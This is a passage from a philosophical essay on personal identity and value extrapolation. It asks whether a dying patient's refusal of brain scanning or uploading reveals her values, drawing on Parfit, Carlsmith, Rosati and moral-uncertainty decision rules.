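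These results support each other, but they are not independent, because Bartels or one of his co-authors worked on each one. Agreement between unconnected laboratories would be stronger evidence.

Tierney and colleagues also ran a study in which they expected beliefs about the self to have no effect. They asked 132 people to imagine having a root canal in a week or in a year, and to say how anxious they were about it now. People were much more anxious about the earlier appointment, but reading that the self changes, rather than that it stays the same, made no detectable difference ($p=.714$). With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, the result fits with what Nichols and Bruno's participants said about painful injections, and with the monastics' fear. Thinking of yourself as a changing bundle of traits may change how much you are willing to save for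 your future self without changing how you feel about pain you expect to suffer.

The experiments do not test reductionism, however. They change how similar people expect to be to their future selves, and someone can expect to change a lot without being a reductionist. A woman who is certain that she has an immortal soul can believe that college will transform her character. In a later book chapter, Urminsky and Bartels discuss the distinction between numerical identity and similarity, and propose studying identity as a subjective construct reflected in people's judgments. That is a reasonable way to study spending, but it means the results bear mainly on Parfit's argument that we may care less about our distant future because connectedness weakens. They provide little evidence about whether people would care less if they thought there was no further fact.

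The gift certificate choices also have a less philosophical explanation. Someone who expects her tastes to change may doubt that she will still want anything from the shop in a year, so she could prefer the smaller certificate now while caring about her future self as much as ever. The donations would be harder to explain this way.

The monastics' results don't fit well with the studies of giving. The monastics reported almost no connection with their future selves, so if the pattern among students held for everyone, they should have been the most generous group, but they were the least generous. The pattern may hold for money but not for life itself, or a belief that someone has just read about in a passage may have a different effect from one she has recited for years. No study has yet given both tasks to the same people.

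### From participants to an extrapolated person

A system that extrapolates Maria's wishes would model what she would want after far more reflection than any of these participants had done. In Latham and colleagues' experiments, people received 85 cents for about seven minutes' work. Their answers are initial views, which might change a good deal after an afternoon's discussion.

Philosophers come closer to having thought the matter through, and some of them answered the same questions in both 2009 and 2020. In this group, the share who held the psychological view rose from 35.6% to 37.7%, the share who accepted a further fact fell from 10.7% to 7.7%, and the share who thought a person would survive the teletransporter fell from 39.5% to 35.9%. These shifts are small, and individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions without affecting the totals. Most of the group presumably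 worked on other topics in those years, but there is no sign that eleven more years of professional philosophy lead people to think a person would survive the teletransporter.

In the experiments with passages, unlike in the surveys, researchers randomly assigned what each person read. These experiments therefore give the best evidence that changing how people think about themselves can change what they choose. But they measure the effect within minutes, and people often adjust to a new idea or forget it. Someone extrapolating Maria's values could not assume that an effect on choices about gift certificates would grow with further reflection or spread to her fear of dying.

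The monastics had lived with the doctrine for much longer than any student had spent with a passage about graduation, but their study, unlike the research with students, can't show what caused their fear. It is good evidence against the simple prediction that anyone who sincerely accepts there is no lasting self will stop being afraid of losing it. A study that followed novices from the day they entered a monastery could show whether the training raises or lowers their fear, or leaves it unchanged. One that included experienced meditators could test whether practice reduces the fear when argument does not.

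The outcome of an extrapolation may depend on what its designers count as reflection. A simulated Maria who spent thirty years reading Parfit might understand reductionism perfectly and still dread the scanner, while thirty years of meditation might rid her of the dread. Yudkowsky's phrases "knew more" and "thought faster" fairly clearly cover the reading, but they less clearly cover the meditation, which affects her feelings as well as her opinions.

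Yudkowsky's phrase "were more the people we wished we were" could cover losing the fear of death, for someone who wanted to lose it. Many of the monastics might want to. Nearly all of them said they use the doctrine to reassure themselves about death, and scholars of their tradition think a good Buddhist would have little fear of it. If a monk wishes he were free of the fear, a system would have some reason to leave it out of his extrapolated wishes, much as Yudkowsky leaves out Fred's hatred. Maria has never said she would like to mind dying less, so the same reasoning would not apply to her, even if her fear felt exactly like the monk's.

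## Whether a revision that most people resist can be a discovery

Suppose a system simulates Maria through thirty years of study, and at the end she asks for the scan. She may have discovered what she wanted from the start, or the study may have changed what she wants. The Maria in the hospital bed still refuses, and perhaps most of the other patients do too. To tell whether their refusal counts against the simulation's result, we need to separate three claims that revisers tend to make together.

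### Persons, past concern and reasons

The first claim is that reductionism about persons is true. The second is that Maria's concern was for continuity all along, although she called it survival. The third is that, now that she knows the truth about persons, she has reason to care about continuity, whether or not she did before.

People can accept some of these claims without the others. Johnston did not believe in souls, but he denied that ordinary self-concern had ever been concern for psychological continuity. On Parfit's Extreme Claim, Maria could have no reason to care about the replica even if reductionism is true. Even if souls exist, she might have cared all along about her memories and character, and not minded which soul carried them.

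People's resistance to reductionism about persons is weak evidence against it, because Parfit expected most people to find it hard to believe even if it is true. For example, if the probability that people would resist reductionism is 0.95 if it is false and 0.9 if it is true, someone who gave it a 50% chance of being true should lower that to just under 49% after learning that people resist it.

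Maria's reaction is much better evidence about her own past concern, provided she understands the choice. Suppose that, after a careful explanation, she would refuse with probability 0.3 if she had always cared about continuity and 0.9 if she had always cared about herself. If the two were equally likely beforehand, her refusal lowers the probability that she cared about continuity from 50% to 25%. But if she believed that the scanner garbled memories, she would probably refuse either way. If those probabilities were 0.8 and 0.9, her refusal would lower it only to 47%.

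She could still be wrong about herself. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. Betty's sincere protests would be poor evidence that she cared about the cause for its own sake.

Whether Maria's refusal counts against the claim about reasons depends on where reasons come from. If they are independent of what anyone wants, as Parfit argued in his later work, Maria may be failing to respond to a reason she has. If they come from what she would want after informed reflection, a refusal that survived such reflection would refute the claim.

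### What the replica would say

When Fred opens box A, his disappointment is evidence about his earlier wish. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a view of this kind from the philosopher Donald Hubin. On this view, when someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, her disappointment is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake, but it doesn't make that true. Peter Railton also thinks people learn from such experiences. *Naturalism and prescriptivity* (Railton 1989) mentions a man who has fewer wild swings of enthusiasm and disappointment now that he has a clearer idea of what is good for him.

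According to Zhuang (2025), Railton thinks values can explain our experience only if they have independence, meaning that the facts about them don't depend on our opinions, and feedback, meaning that they can affect our thoughts and actions. Fred's diamond has both, because it is in box B whatever he thinks, and he is surprised when he opens box A and finds it empty.

Feedback lets people discover things they strongly resist. Suppose Fred has three boxes, one with a diamond in it. He picks one, and a host who knows which box has the diamond always opens an empty box from the other two and offers him a swap. Swapping raises his chance from one in three to two in three, though most people insist it makes no difference. If Fred doesn't believe the proof, he can play a few hundred rounds and count how often swapping wins.

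Maria cannot do anything similar. If there is a further fact about whether she would wake up after the scan, it is independent of her opinions but gives no feedback, because the replica would be glad either way. Even a million glad replicas would leave the odds between the two views where they were. (On the accounts that let attitudes settle survival, the fact is not independent in the first place.)

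Someone's later approval of a change can mislead even when nobody doubts that the person survived it. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky notes that he would think heroin was a great idea if he were addicted to it, but he doesn't want a system to treat this as a reason to give it to him. He wants it to judge future experiences by his present values, including how much he now values satisfying desires he might later acquire. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who read it would approve of the change afterwards, but beforehand she has good reason not to be reassured by that.

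Judged this way, the replica's gladness counts for as much as Maria now cares about it, which on the earlier figures is at most 10. A reviser can fairly answer that the case for the scan never rested on what the replica would say, since Parfit relied on arguments about fission and the brain. But then using the scanner can't confirm those arguments.

### A thousand Marias

The system could instead look for agreement among a thousand simulated Marias, varying their starting beliefs and the order in which they read. Some would begin sure they have souls, others as animalists, and each would read Parfit either before or after Johnston. If nearly all of them ended up asking for the scan, it would be hard to attribute this to their starting beliefs or reading order.

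The reading order might matter a great deal, though. Suppose that 80% of the Marias who read Parfit first ask for the scan, and 20% of those who read Johnston first do. If the designers give half the Marias each order, 50% ask for it. If they have three-quarters read Parfit first, 65% do. The total then reflects the designers' choice of reading order more than it reflects Maria. Carlsmith thinks ordinary values often depend on order in this way. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency, so you move to Delaware with her and read Seneca. He worries that order could still matter for a person who eventually read and experienced everything.

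Computer models of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit, give some reason to doubt that reflection leads everyone to the same views. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) presents a model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it is surprisingly hard for a community to settle on a small number of them. In the model in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023), reflection increased agreement but did not produce unique results. Neither model is about persons or survival, so they show only that convergence can't be taken for granted.

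Disagreement between people also matters less for some purposes than for others. People will never agree on the best flavour of ice cream, but each of them can discover which one she likes. Similarly, to learn what Maria cared about all along, the system needs only her own extrapolations to agree with each other. CEV also needs different people's extrapolated wishes to agree, so what most patients say today matters mainly as evidence of what they would say after extrapolation.

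Agreement can also have a bad cause. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, however carefully they try to avoid it. All thousand Marias would then agree, and the system would have no sign that anything had gone wrong. He discusses a partial safeguard, which he credits to Carl Shulman, of checking whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a gifted tutor could get Maria to dread falling asleep as easily as to welcome the scanner, her conversion is evidence of the tutor's skill. The check would miss an idea that misleads people because of its content. It would also cast doubt on harmless attachments, since people grow fond of their home towns more or less regardless of what the towns are like.

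The simulations might also stop too soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes David Lewis's view that if our official theories conflict with "what we cannot help thinking outside the philosophy room", we have not reached a real equilibrium. Parfit had not reached one by that standard, because he said he would not look forward to his Replica's life. A simulated Maria might accept the scan in a seminar but panic at the scanning room, so the system should test her reactions in both places.

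### Whether the scan can engage her

Railton proposed a requirement that might rule out some revisions altogether. He held that whatever is good for a person in itself must be connected with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive". Otherwise, our picture of her good would be intolerably alienated. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, observes that many philosophers think this requirement expresses something true but disagree about exactly what it requires.

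The reviser needs the scan to attract Maria as a way of going on with her own life, and at present it doesn't. If any attraction were enough, the scan would pass easily, since she would like her children to have someone who could look after them. But that attraction shows only that the replica would be good for the children.

A reviser could say that using the scanner only has to attract Maria once she understands it. Sobel defends this reading by arguing that butter pecan ice cream suits a woman who would love it as soon as she tasted it, even if she has no desire for it now. But Maria can't test the scanner by trying it, because the woman who comes out might be somebody else. She can only consider the idea carefully and see whether it appeals to her. If it doesn't, however well she understands it, then on Railton's requirement using the scanner is not good for her.

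### Why an idealised desire should count

All of these tests assume that what Maria would want under better conditions has some authority over what she wants now. Carlsmith calls the most ambitious version of this assumption idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealising procedure. The "because" means that her idealised attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than merely detecting a value it already had.

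The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2005 that people who hold such views cannot explain why they idealise desires. He compared this to replacing the battery in a watch. We do so because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and a new battery would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if Maria's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why a system should improve them first. Enoch concluded that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on people's actual desires, but those desires often give the wrong answers. Idealised desires give better answers, but the obvious reason to rely on them is that they track values that don't depend on anyone's desires. He made an exception for subjectivists who admit that ordinary thinking about value assumes such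 independent truths and propose to replace that way of thinking.

Sobel replies that an informed desire is more truly a desire for its object. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are badly matched. She wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. Idealising is meant to give her an accurate forecast, including a vivid sense of what each option would be like. Sobel compares this with a careful taste test, in which people clean their palates between flavours and try them in different orders. The organisers can design such a test without knowing which flavour a taster will prefer. He seems right that this gives subjectivists a reason to idealise that doesn't assume independent values, though Enoch rejected this answer in a reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

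Sobel's answer explains well why Fred's friend should give him box B. It is harder to apply to Maria, because a forecast has to describe what the scan would be like for her. Everyone agrees on what waking up would be like for the woman who woke up. If that woman is Maria, the forecast is a healthy body and a happy family, but if she isn't, Maria would experience nothing after the scan. Nobody can finish the forecast without first deciding whether Maria survives, and she wanted the forecast partly to help her decide what to think about that.

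Carlsmith raises a more general problem by contrasting people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot in its design. However clever the programmers made Clippy, they could use the slot to check that its values had stayed the same. Human beings have no such slot, so somebody has to choose the idealising procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing.

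The designers could pick a procedure without consulting Maria's attitudes, such as giving her full information. They would still have to decide which theory of persons counts as information. Even if they chose the right theory, facts alone may not tell her how to resolve a conflict between her wish to keep this body and her wish to see her children grow up.

Those extrapolating a person's values could follow her own views about how to do it, including any wish to have her fear of dying left alone. This respects her, but it exempts her opinions about idealising from correction while leaving everything else about her open to it. She may also be ambivalent about those opinions.

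Finally, they could use the procedure Maria would choose if she were idealised. This is circular, and almost any procedure could pass. If ten years of reading Parfit had converted her to his view, she would recommend doing the same, and likewise with Swinburne.

Carlsmith concludes that our idealised selves are more like advisers, whom we can choose to follow or not. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, but Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. He also points out that a person's possible selves may agree on a lot, even if not on everything. For example, hardly any of his own would devote their lives to eating bricks. Similarly, nearly every plausible version of Maria would take a reliable cure if one existed, and they might disagree only about the scan.

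If he is right, there may be no answer to whether the thirty years revealed Maria's wish or replaced it. Parfit said much the same about whether the patient in the middle of the Combined Spectrum is still alive. If there is no answer, neither the system nor the simulated Maria can discover what the real Maria should want, and the real Maria has to decide.

### An adviser too unlike her

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, thinks that a person's fully informed self, which she calls the Ideal Advisor, might not be able to speak for that person. The Ideal Advisor would see every life open to the person, including how each would look to the person living it. People often imagine that they could choose well if they had this view.

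A review by Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's two objections. First, the adviser may care about things the person doesn't. For instance, to understand how much a blunt woman hurts her friends, her adviser has to feel empathy for them. If she has none herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no need to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. Second, Rosati doubts that the adviser makes sense. A person who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of insensitivity is choosing which capacities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that he had no settled personality on which to base a preference.

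Norlin thinks Rosati raises awkward questions about this adviser but does not prove that such an adviser is impossible. He also notes that her objections apply only if the adviser must know everything about the options, not if he needs to know only as much as the person herself could take in. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts by treating a person's ideals as part of what motivates her.

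Maria's adviser would have to appreciate what it is like both to dread the scanner and to see it as a fast trip to recovery. Someone who could take up either attitude at will might not feel Maria's dread, and the system needs to assess that dread.

Rosati's worry creates a special problem for some reductionists. Carlsmith illustrates how alien an idealised self could be with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe would rather fill the world with tiny flowing mirrors than with happy puppies, for reasons he can't explain to the original Joe. Carlsmith suggests that it may not matter whether he and galaxy Joe are the same person, since some form of psychological continuity might be what counts. But psychological connectedness comes in degrees, so people who think it matters should expect an adviser's standing to vary with it.

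Suppose Maria has 1,000 direct psychological links to herself tomorrow. If she spent a month reading about replicas and changed her mind, she might keep 950 of those links. After ten thousand simulated years, she might have 20. Parfit thought a woman of forty could rationally care less about being ninety because the links would be fewer. By the same reasoning, Maria could rationally give less weight to what that later self would want. A reviser who overrode her on that self's advice would be relying on someone who, by the reviser's own theory, has little to do with her.

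He could reply that Maria is still psychologically continuous with her adviser after ten thousand years. That works if only continuity matters, but she could be continuous in the same way with many other possible advisers who have different opinions. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recommends idealising in small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. This would help avoid sudden mistakes, but small steps can still add up to a large change, as they do when Parfit's patient is gradually turned into Greta Garbo.

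Another reply is that advisers don't need to resemble the people they advise. Maria trusts her doctor, who has none of her memories. But she trusts the doctor about her illness, not about what to want. Subjectivists listen to the idealised Maria about what to want because those wants are supposed to be Maria's own.

This problem is less serious for people who don't think connectedness matters. A believer in souls can say that the woman Maria would have become after ten thousand years has the same soul, so she is fully Maria, and an animalist can say that she is the same organism. A replica fresh from the machine would have all 1,000 links, so the problem is not an objection to the scan. But it gives reductionists who value connectedness a reason to base their argument on what Maria would think after a month, even if the distant adviser agrees with them.

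### Whales, witches and survivors

People once believed that whales were fish. When naturalists showed that whales are mammals, people kept the word and corrected the theory. People also believed in witches, but when they stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there had never been any witches, although the women whom courts had condemned were real. If there are no souls, Maria might keep the word "survive" and correct her theory of what survival is, or she might conclude that no one has ever survived.

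Philosophers have tried to explain the difference with theories of reference. On a description theory, a word refers to whatever best fits the description that competent speakers associate with it, or to nothing if nothing fits well enough. On a causal-historical theory, people attach a word to something and then pass the word on, so it still refers to that thing even if they have false beliefs about it. Saul Kripke, who did much to develop the causal theory, thought that tigers would still be tigers if we learned that they have three legs and that an optical illusion had always hidden this.

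*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) shows that the same facts about the brain can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the theory of reference. Some philosophers argue that neuroscience will prove everyday psychology so wrong that there are no beliefs or desires. William Lycan, who preferred a causal theory of reference, replied that we would simply have been wrong about what beliefs and desires are.

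For Maria, both kinds of theory leave a further choice. This is what each would imply if there are no souls:

| What "survive" refers to | Does a cured Maria survive? | Does Maria survive the scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever fits "my soul continues" | No | No |
| Whatever fits "someone wakes up with my mind" | Yes | Yes |
| What underlay past cases, if that was a living organism | Yes | No |
| What underlay past cases, if that was psychological continuity | Yes | Yes |

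If "survive" meant only that a soul continues, and there are no souls, nobody would ever have survived a cold. Maria would hardly accept that she had not survived her last one, so the word seems closer to "whale". But this doesn't settle whether it covers the replica. Iikawa and Sasaki discuss a similar difficulty for causal theories of reference, known as the qua problem, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*. Someone who points at a tiger and names it is also pointing at a cat, a mammal and an animal, and the pointing doesn't settle which kind the name is for. Similarly, people learned the word "survive" from cases such as patients and shipwrecked sailors, and those cases don't settle which kind of continuity the word is for.

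The word "survive" may not refer to the same thing every time. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that terms for natural kinds, such as species and substances, sometimes have a descriptive reading and sometimes a causal one, depending on the conversation. If "survive" works similarly, Maria could truthfully tell a priest that nobody survives without a soul and, a minute later, tell her doctor that she survived pneumonia.

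Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, tried to test such theories with the catoblepas, a bull-like animal with scales and poisonous breath. In their story, medieval biologists described it after seeing wildebeest and getting the details wrong. When asked what textbooks should say about catoblepas, 30 people implied that they were real, 23 implied that they were not, and 27 gave answers that the researchers could not classify. Two other groups each judged a single statement. In one, 89% agreed that catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described, and in the other, 82.5% agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. When 62 people judged both statements, half contradicted themselves.

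This looks like good evidence for ambiguity, but none of the people who explained their contradictory answers showed any awareness of using the word in two senses. Devitt and Porter think a more likely explanation is that people can't use an unfamiliar word competently in a strange story. They also suspect that no single theory fits all kind terms. *Fake gnus!* (2021) argues that the experiments behind the ambiguity theory don't support it at all.

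"Survive" is a familiar word, but a scanner that replaces people is at least as strange as a catoblepas. When patients contradict themselves about whether they would survive it, this may show only that they have never needed a rule for such a case. Mallon and colleagues would distrust any conclusion about Maria that depended on a theory of reference, because philosophers test these theories against intuitions about cases. Their earlier experiments found that American and Hong Kong students tended to have different intuitions about whom a name refers to.

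A simpler reason why reference can't settle what the system should do is that people can correct the system about what they want. Suppose linguists proved that "survive", as English speakers use it, covers replicas. Maria could say that she had chosen the wrong word and wants this organism, or this soul, to continue. If they proved that it doesn't cover replicas, the man in the next room could say that he never cared about surviving in that sense. The word's meaning is still some evidence of what they want.

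### What a refusal is evidence of

A refusal is evidence of error when it depends on something the person would want corrected. Loeb (1995) describes wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The desire would vanish, and everyone would count that as progress. Correcting a false rumour about garbled memories would be the same kind of progress, and so would showing Maria the source of her refusal if, like Betty, she would then disown it.

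Maria's refusal is evidence about her values if she understands the scan and the arguments, still refuses whichever side she hears first, and does so for reasons that fit the rest of what she cares about. For example, she might also reject a perfect replica of her daughter and say that she would keep taking her medicine even if she had no soul. It would then be very hard to maintain that she had cared about continuity all along. Someone could still argue that she has reason to start caring about it now, but that is a proposal for Maria to consider, and acting on it without her agreement could not be justified as giving her what she had always wanted.

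Some resistance is not evidence for or against the revision. An instinctive fear of the scanner would probably make Maria flinch even if she cared only about continuity, just as people flinch on a glass floor that they know will hold them. Answers that change with the wording of a question are also weak evidence, as is a quick "no" from someone who has never heard of replicas.

Reductionism could therefore be a discovery about persons even if every patient in the hospital refused. It would reveal what the patients had valued all along only if their resistance faded as they learned things they already accepted as relevant. This could happen for some patients and not others. If the man in the next room stops resisting after a month of reading and Maria doesn't, he may have found out what he always cared about, while she may have learned that she cares about something else.

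## What a system could do while the question is open

Maria's system may have to act before anyone knows what survival consists in or what she would think after a month of reading. One option is to extend the earlier calculation for the scan: give each view of survival a probability, then pick the treatment with the best average value. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) call this method maximising expected choiceworthiness when it is applied to moral theories, and it works the same way for theories of survival.

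### Two years or a hundred

Suppose Maria's doctors find a treatment that is certain to give her two more years. The hospital could instead upload her, which would destroy her brain and run an emulation of it on a computer for a hundred years. Suppose we count only years that preserve what matters in survival, and let $c$ be the degree of confidence that uploaded years do so. Uploading is then worth $100c$ and the treatment is worth 2, so uploading is better whenever $c$ is above 2%. For a healthy patient choosing between 40 ordinary years and 45 uploaded ones, uploading is better only if $45c$ is more than 40, so $c$ must be above about 89%.

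The credence $c$ has to combine the chance that the emulation would be conscious with the chance that a conscious emulation would give Maria what matters. If the system puts these chances at 60% and 30%, $c$ is 18%. That is nine times what Maria's case requires, but far too low for the healthy patient.

Agar's *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011) reaches a similar verdict about healthy people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to move their minds into computers, while the philosopher John Searle argued that computers only manipulate symbols and never think. Agar holds that even someone who is 80% sure Kurzweil is right should refuse to upload, because medicine that leaves the brain intact will offer many of the same benefits without the risk of death. For the healthy patient here, at 80% confidence, uploading gives 36 expected years and refusing gives 40. Agar grants that uploading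 could be rational for someone with a terminal illness, who has little to lose.

Maria's case is more troubling than that concession suggests. Suppose she has thought about uploading for months and gives it a 3% chance of preserving what matters. Uploading then has an expected value of three years of life, against two without it, so the system uploads her although she is 97% sure that this will kill her. If the system uses its own credences instead of hers, it could upload her even if she were certain that she would die. And if the computer could run for ten thousand years, any chance above 0.02% would be enough. Newberry and Ord use the term fanaticism for this problem, in which a view dominates the decision because so much would be gained if it were true, however implausible it is.

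A system could reduce the problem by giving later years less weight. Agar points out that most people don't think a prize of $100 million is a hundred times as good as one of $1 million, and he expects them to feel similarly about the largest gains from uploading. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, the thresholds would rise:

| | Ordinary years | Uploaded years | Threshold if every year counts equally | Threshold with square roots |
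|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 2 | 100 | 2% | 14% |
| Healthy patient | 40 | 45 | 89% | 94% |

At 14%, though, a view that the system thinks is probably false can still overrule Maria.

Surveys are an unreliable source for $c$ because people's answers depend on more than the evidence about persons. About 27% of philosophers told PhilPapers that a person would survive uploading, and using that share as $c$ would put it above both of Maria's thresholds. But *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* reports that beliefs about an afterlife and a sense of meaning in life predict whether people approve of uploading. A poll in a country with different religious beliefs could therefore give a different $c$, even if nobody there had learned anything new about survival. A threshold of 2% is also so low that careless answers could push $c$ past it, since a few people in any large survey tick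 boxes almost at random.

### Asking the patient

People behind the veil of ignorance would choose the rule of asking each patient. Under that rule, Maria gets her two years, the man in the next room, who wants to be uploaded, gets his hundred, and nobody has to estimate $c$. Avoiding that estimate is a large advantage, because any value above 2% would have Maria uploaded against her will.

Consent gives less protection once the man is an upload. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that informed consent does not reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult. An employer could look for an unusually compliant mind, get its agreement, and copy it until there was an enormous exploited underclass, all of whom had consented.

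Consent doesn't make every procedure legal for ordinary patients either. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with an inoperable brain tumour, wanted technicians to freeze him before the tumour destroyed his brain, hoping that later doctors could revive and cure him. According to McGill University's account of the case, the authorities made clear that they would bring murder charges against anyone who took part. The California Court of Appeals, in *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), expressed sympathy but held that he had no constitutional right to the procedure. The judges accepted that patients may refuse treatment even when they will die without it, but Donaldson wanted other people to act, and he recognised that his helper would be committing a homicide.

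California's statute counts a person as dead once their circulation and breathing, or all the functions of their brain, have irreversibly stopped. Uploading would permanently stop all of these in Maria's body. A hospital subject to this law probably couldn't upload the man next door, even if he clearly asked for it.

### Giving every view a veto on killing

A system could adopt a rule like the court's and refuse to do anything that would be killing under at least one view of persons. It would then never upload Maria. The rule resembles CEV's preference for "no" over "yes", but under this rule the system would reject the plan because of a theory, even if no patient objects.

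In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) objects that a principle of avoiding acts that might entail death can't guide anyone, because too many acts fall under it. For example, if a person lasts only as long as an unbroken stream of consciousness, then general anaesthesia kills every patient. A system that gave that view a veto could never allow an operation under general anaesthesia.

Agar's paper is partly open to this objection. He says at one point that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain that Kurzweil is right, but elsewhere he requires only that the probability of death be well above zero. Giving a veto only to views with a credence of at least, say, 10% would allow anaesthetics. But the system would then have to estimate credences, which the veto was supposed to make unnecessary.

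A veto may also fail to keep the patient alive. Donaldson told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that if the courts turned him down, he would starve himself so that technicians could freeze him before his brain deteriorated, without anyone being prosecuted. The man next door might do something similar.

One could weaken the ban with the doctrine of double effect, which can permit an act with a foreseen bad effect if, among other conditions, the good effect is proportionate to the bad one. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* applies this to freezing people before they die, and doubts that the good effect is proportionate because freezing damages tissue and the chance of revival is low. That seems a sensible way to think about Donaldson's case, but it means weighing probabilities again, which a veto rules out.

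The veto is most useful as a default for patients who can't say what they want but may soon be able to. If someone arrives unconscious with two years to live and could wake next month, the hospital should not upload her in the meantime.

### Waiting

Donaldson's doctors expected him to die by August 1993. According to the Cryonics Archive's *The Thomas Donaldson Case*, his cancer stayed in remission for 18 years. He had wanted the right to be frozen only if the tumour began to grow again. If technicians had frozen him as soon as his doctors made their prediction, he would have lost most of those years.

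Maria could also wait, an option not included in the earlier choice between two years and a hundred. She would live her two years and then upload, which is worth $2+100c$ if the disease is certain to leave her alive with her brain intact until then. That is better than uploading now at any credence $c$, and at least as good as never uploading. If there is a probability $d$ that the disease kills her suddenly or ruins her brain first, waiting is worth $2+100c(1-d)$, which is better than uploading now as long as $cd$ is below 2%. With $c$ at 20%, she should wait unless $d$ is above 10%. Donaldson feared that his own risk of this kind was high.

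But after two years, uploading Maria and letting her die are both irreversible, so a preference for reversible steps doesn't help the system choose between them. A harmless scanner would help a little, because the hospital could store a recording of her without running it. Hardly any view of persons counts that as killing, and her family could argue later about whether to run it. Maria might still refuse because she doesn't want anyone to be able to make another her.

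Bostrom and Shulman would like societies to avoid making many permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them. They suggest that saved earlier states of a digital mind could inspect later changes to it and veto them. This might protect the man next door after his upload, if somebody talked him into becoming more obedient. It can't help Maria decide whether to upload, because she objects to starting up a saved Maria in the first place.

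One cautious-looking compromise is to replace a person's neurons with electronics one at a time. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) disputes that this has any advantage over copying the brain all at once. The early steps might at least be reversible. Agar imagines surgeons who replace the part of a patient's brain that does arithmetic with an implant, keep the tissue, and ask her whether multiplying feels any different. He thinks she might notice nothing even if the implant didn't think at all, because it would still pass the answers to the rest of her mind. If so, she could lose her mind bit by bit, as in Alzheimer's disease, but without the failures that reveal the loss, so she would never see a reason to go back even though she could at every step.

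### A parliament of views

Newberry and Ord develop a suggestion that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in 2006. Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. But they bargain as if a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to make deals with small parties.

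If the system's credence that uploading preserves what matters is 3%, three of the parliament's hundred delegates favour uploading and 97 regard it as death. Those three get no more votes if the upload would last ten thousand years instead of a hundred, so the parliament avoids fanaticism.

The three can bargain because the other 97 want to avoid the lottery. The 97 believe it carries a 3% chance of losing Maria's two years, an expected loss of about 22 days, so they would give up as much as three weeks of her life to be rid of it. If they agree to upload her in her final week, they lose seven days, and the three get nearly everything they wanted.

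The compromise is ingenious, but Maria would hate it because she has refused, and in her last week the system would still do something that she and 97% of its parliament regard as killing her. The compromise also works only if the majority judges killing by the years of life lost. Delegates who thought killing was wrong whatever they got in return wouldn't give up even a day of her life, though they might agree to preserve her brain after she had died naturally. The parliament therefore seems better suited to patients who have asked the system to decide for them than to patients who have already decided.

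Its decisions can also be inconsistent. Go back to Maria's earlier choice between the scan, ordinary care (a one-in-five chance) and the memory-erasing drug (an even chance). Give a third of the delegates to each of these views:

| View | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity is what matters | Scan | Care | Drug |
| Her psychology matters, but only in the same brain | Care | Drug | Scan |
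| The organism matters most (100), but a replica is worth 30 because it could raise the children | Drug | Scan | Care |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer the scan to care, two-thirds prefer care to the drug, and two-thirds prefer the drug to the scan. If the hospital has only two of the three one day, Maria's treatment depends on which one is missing. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this kind of inconsistency is a major theoretical defect. Deciding everything at once would reduce the problem, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to.

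Bargaining is easier when people can divide what they are bargaining over. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. A hospital could divide its research budget between cures and better scanners in this way, but it has to either upload Maria or not.

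### Votes, killings and wills

Patients can make different choices about the scanner, but a society needs common rules about the people who come out of it. Suppose an uploaded man makes 999 copies of himself the day before a referendum. If each copy can vote, he has turned one vote into a thousand.

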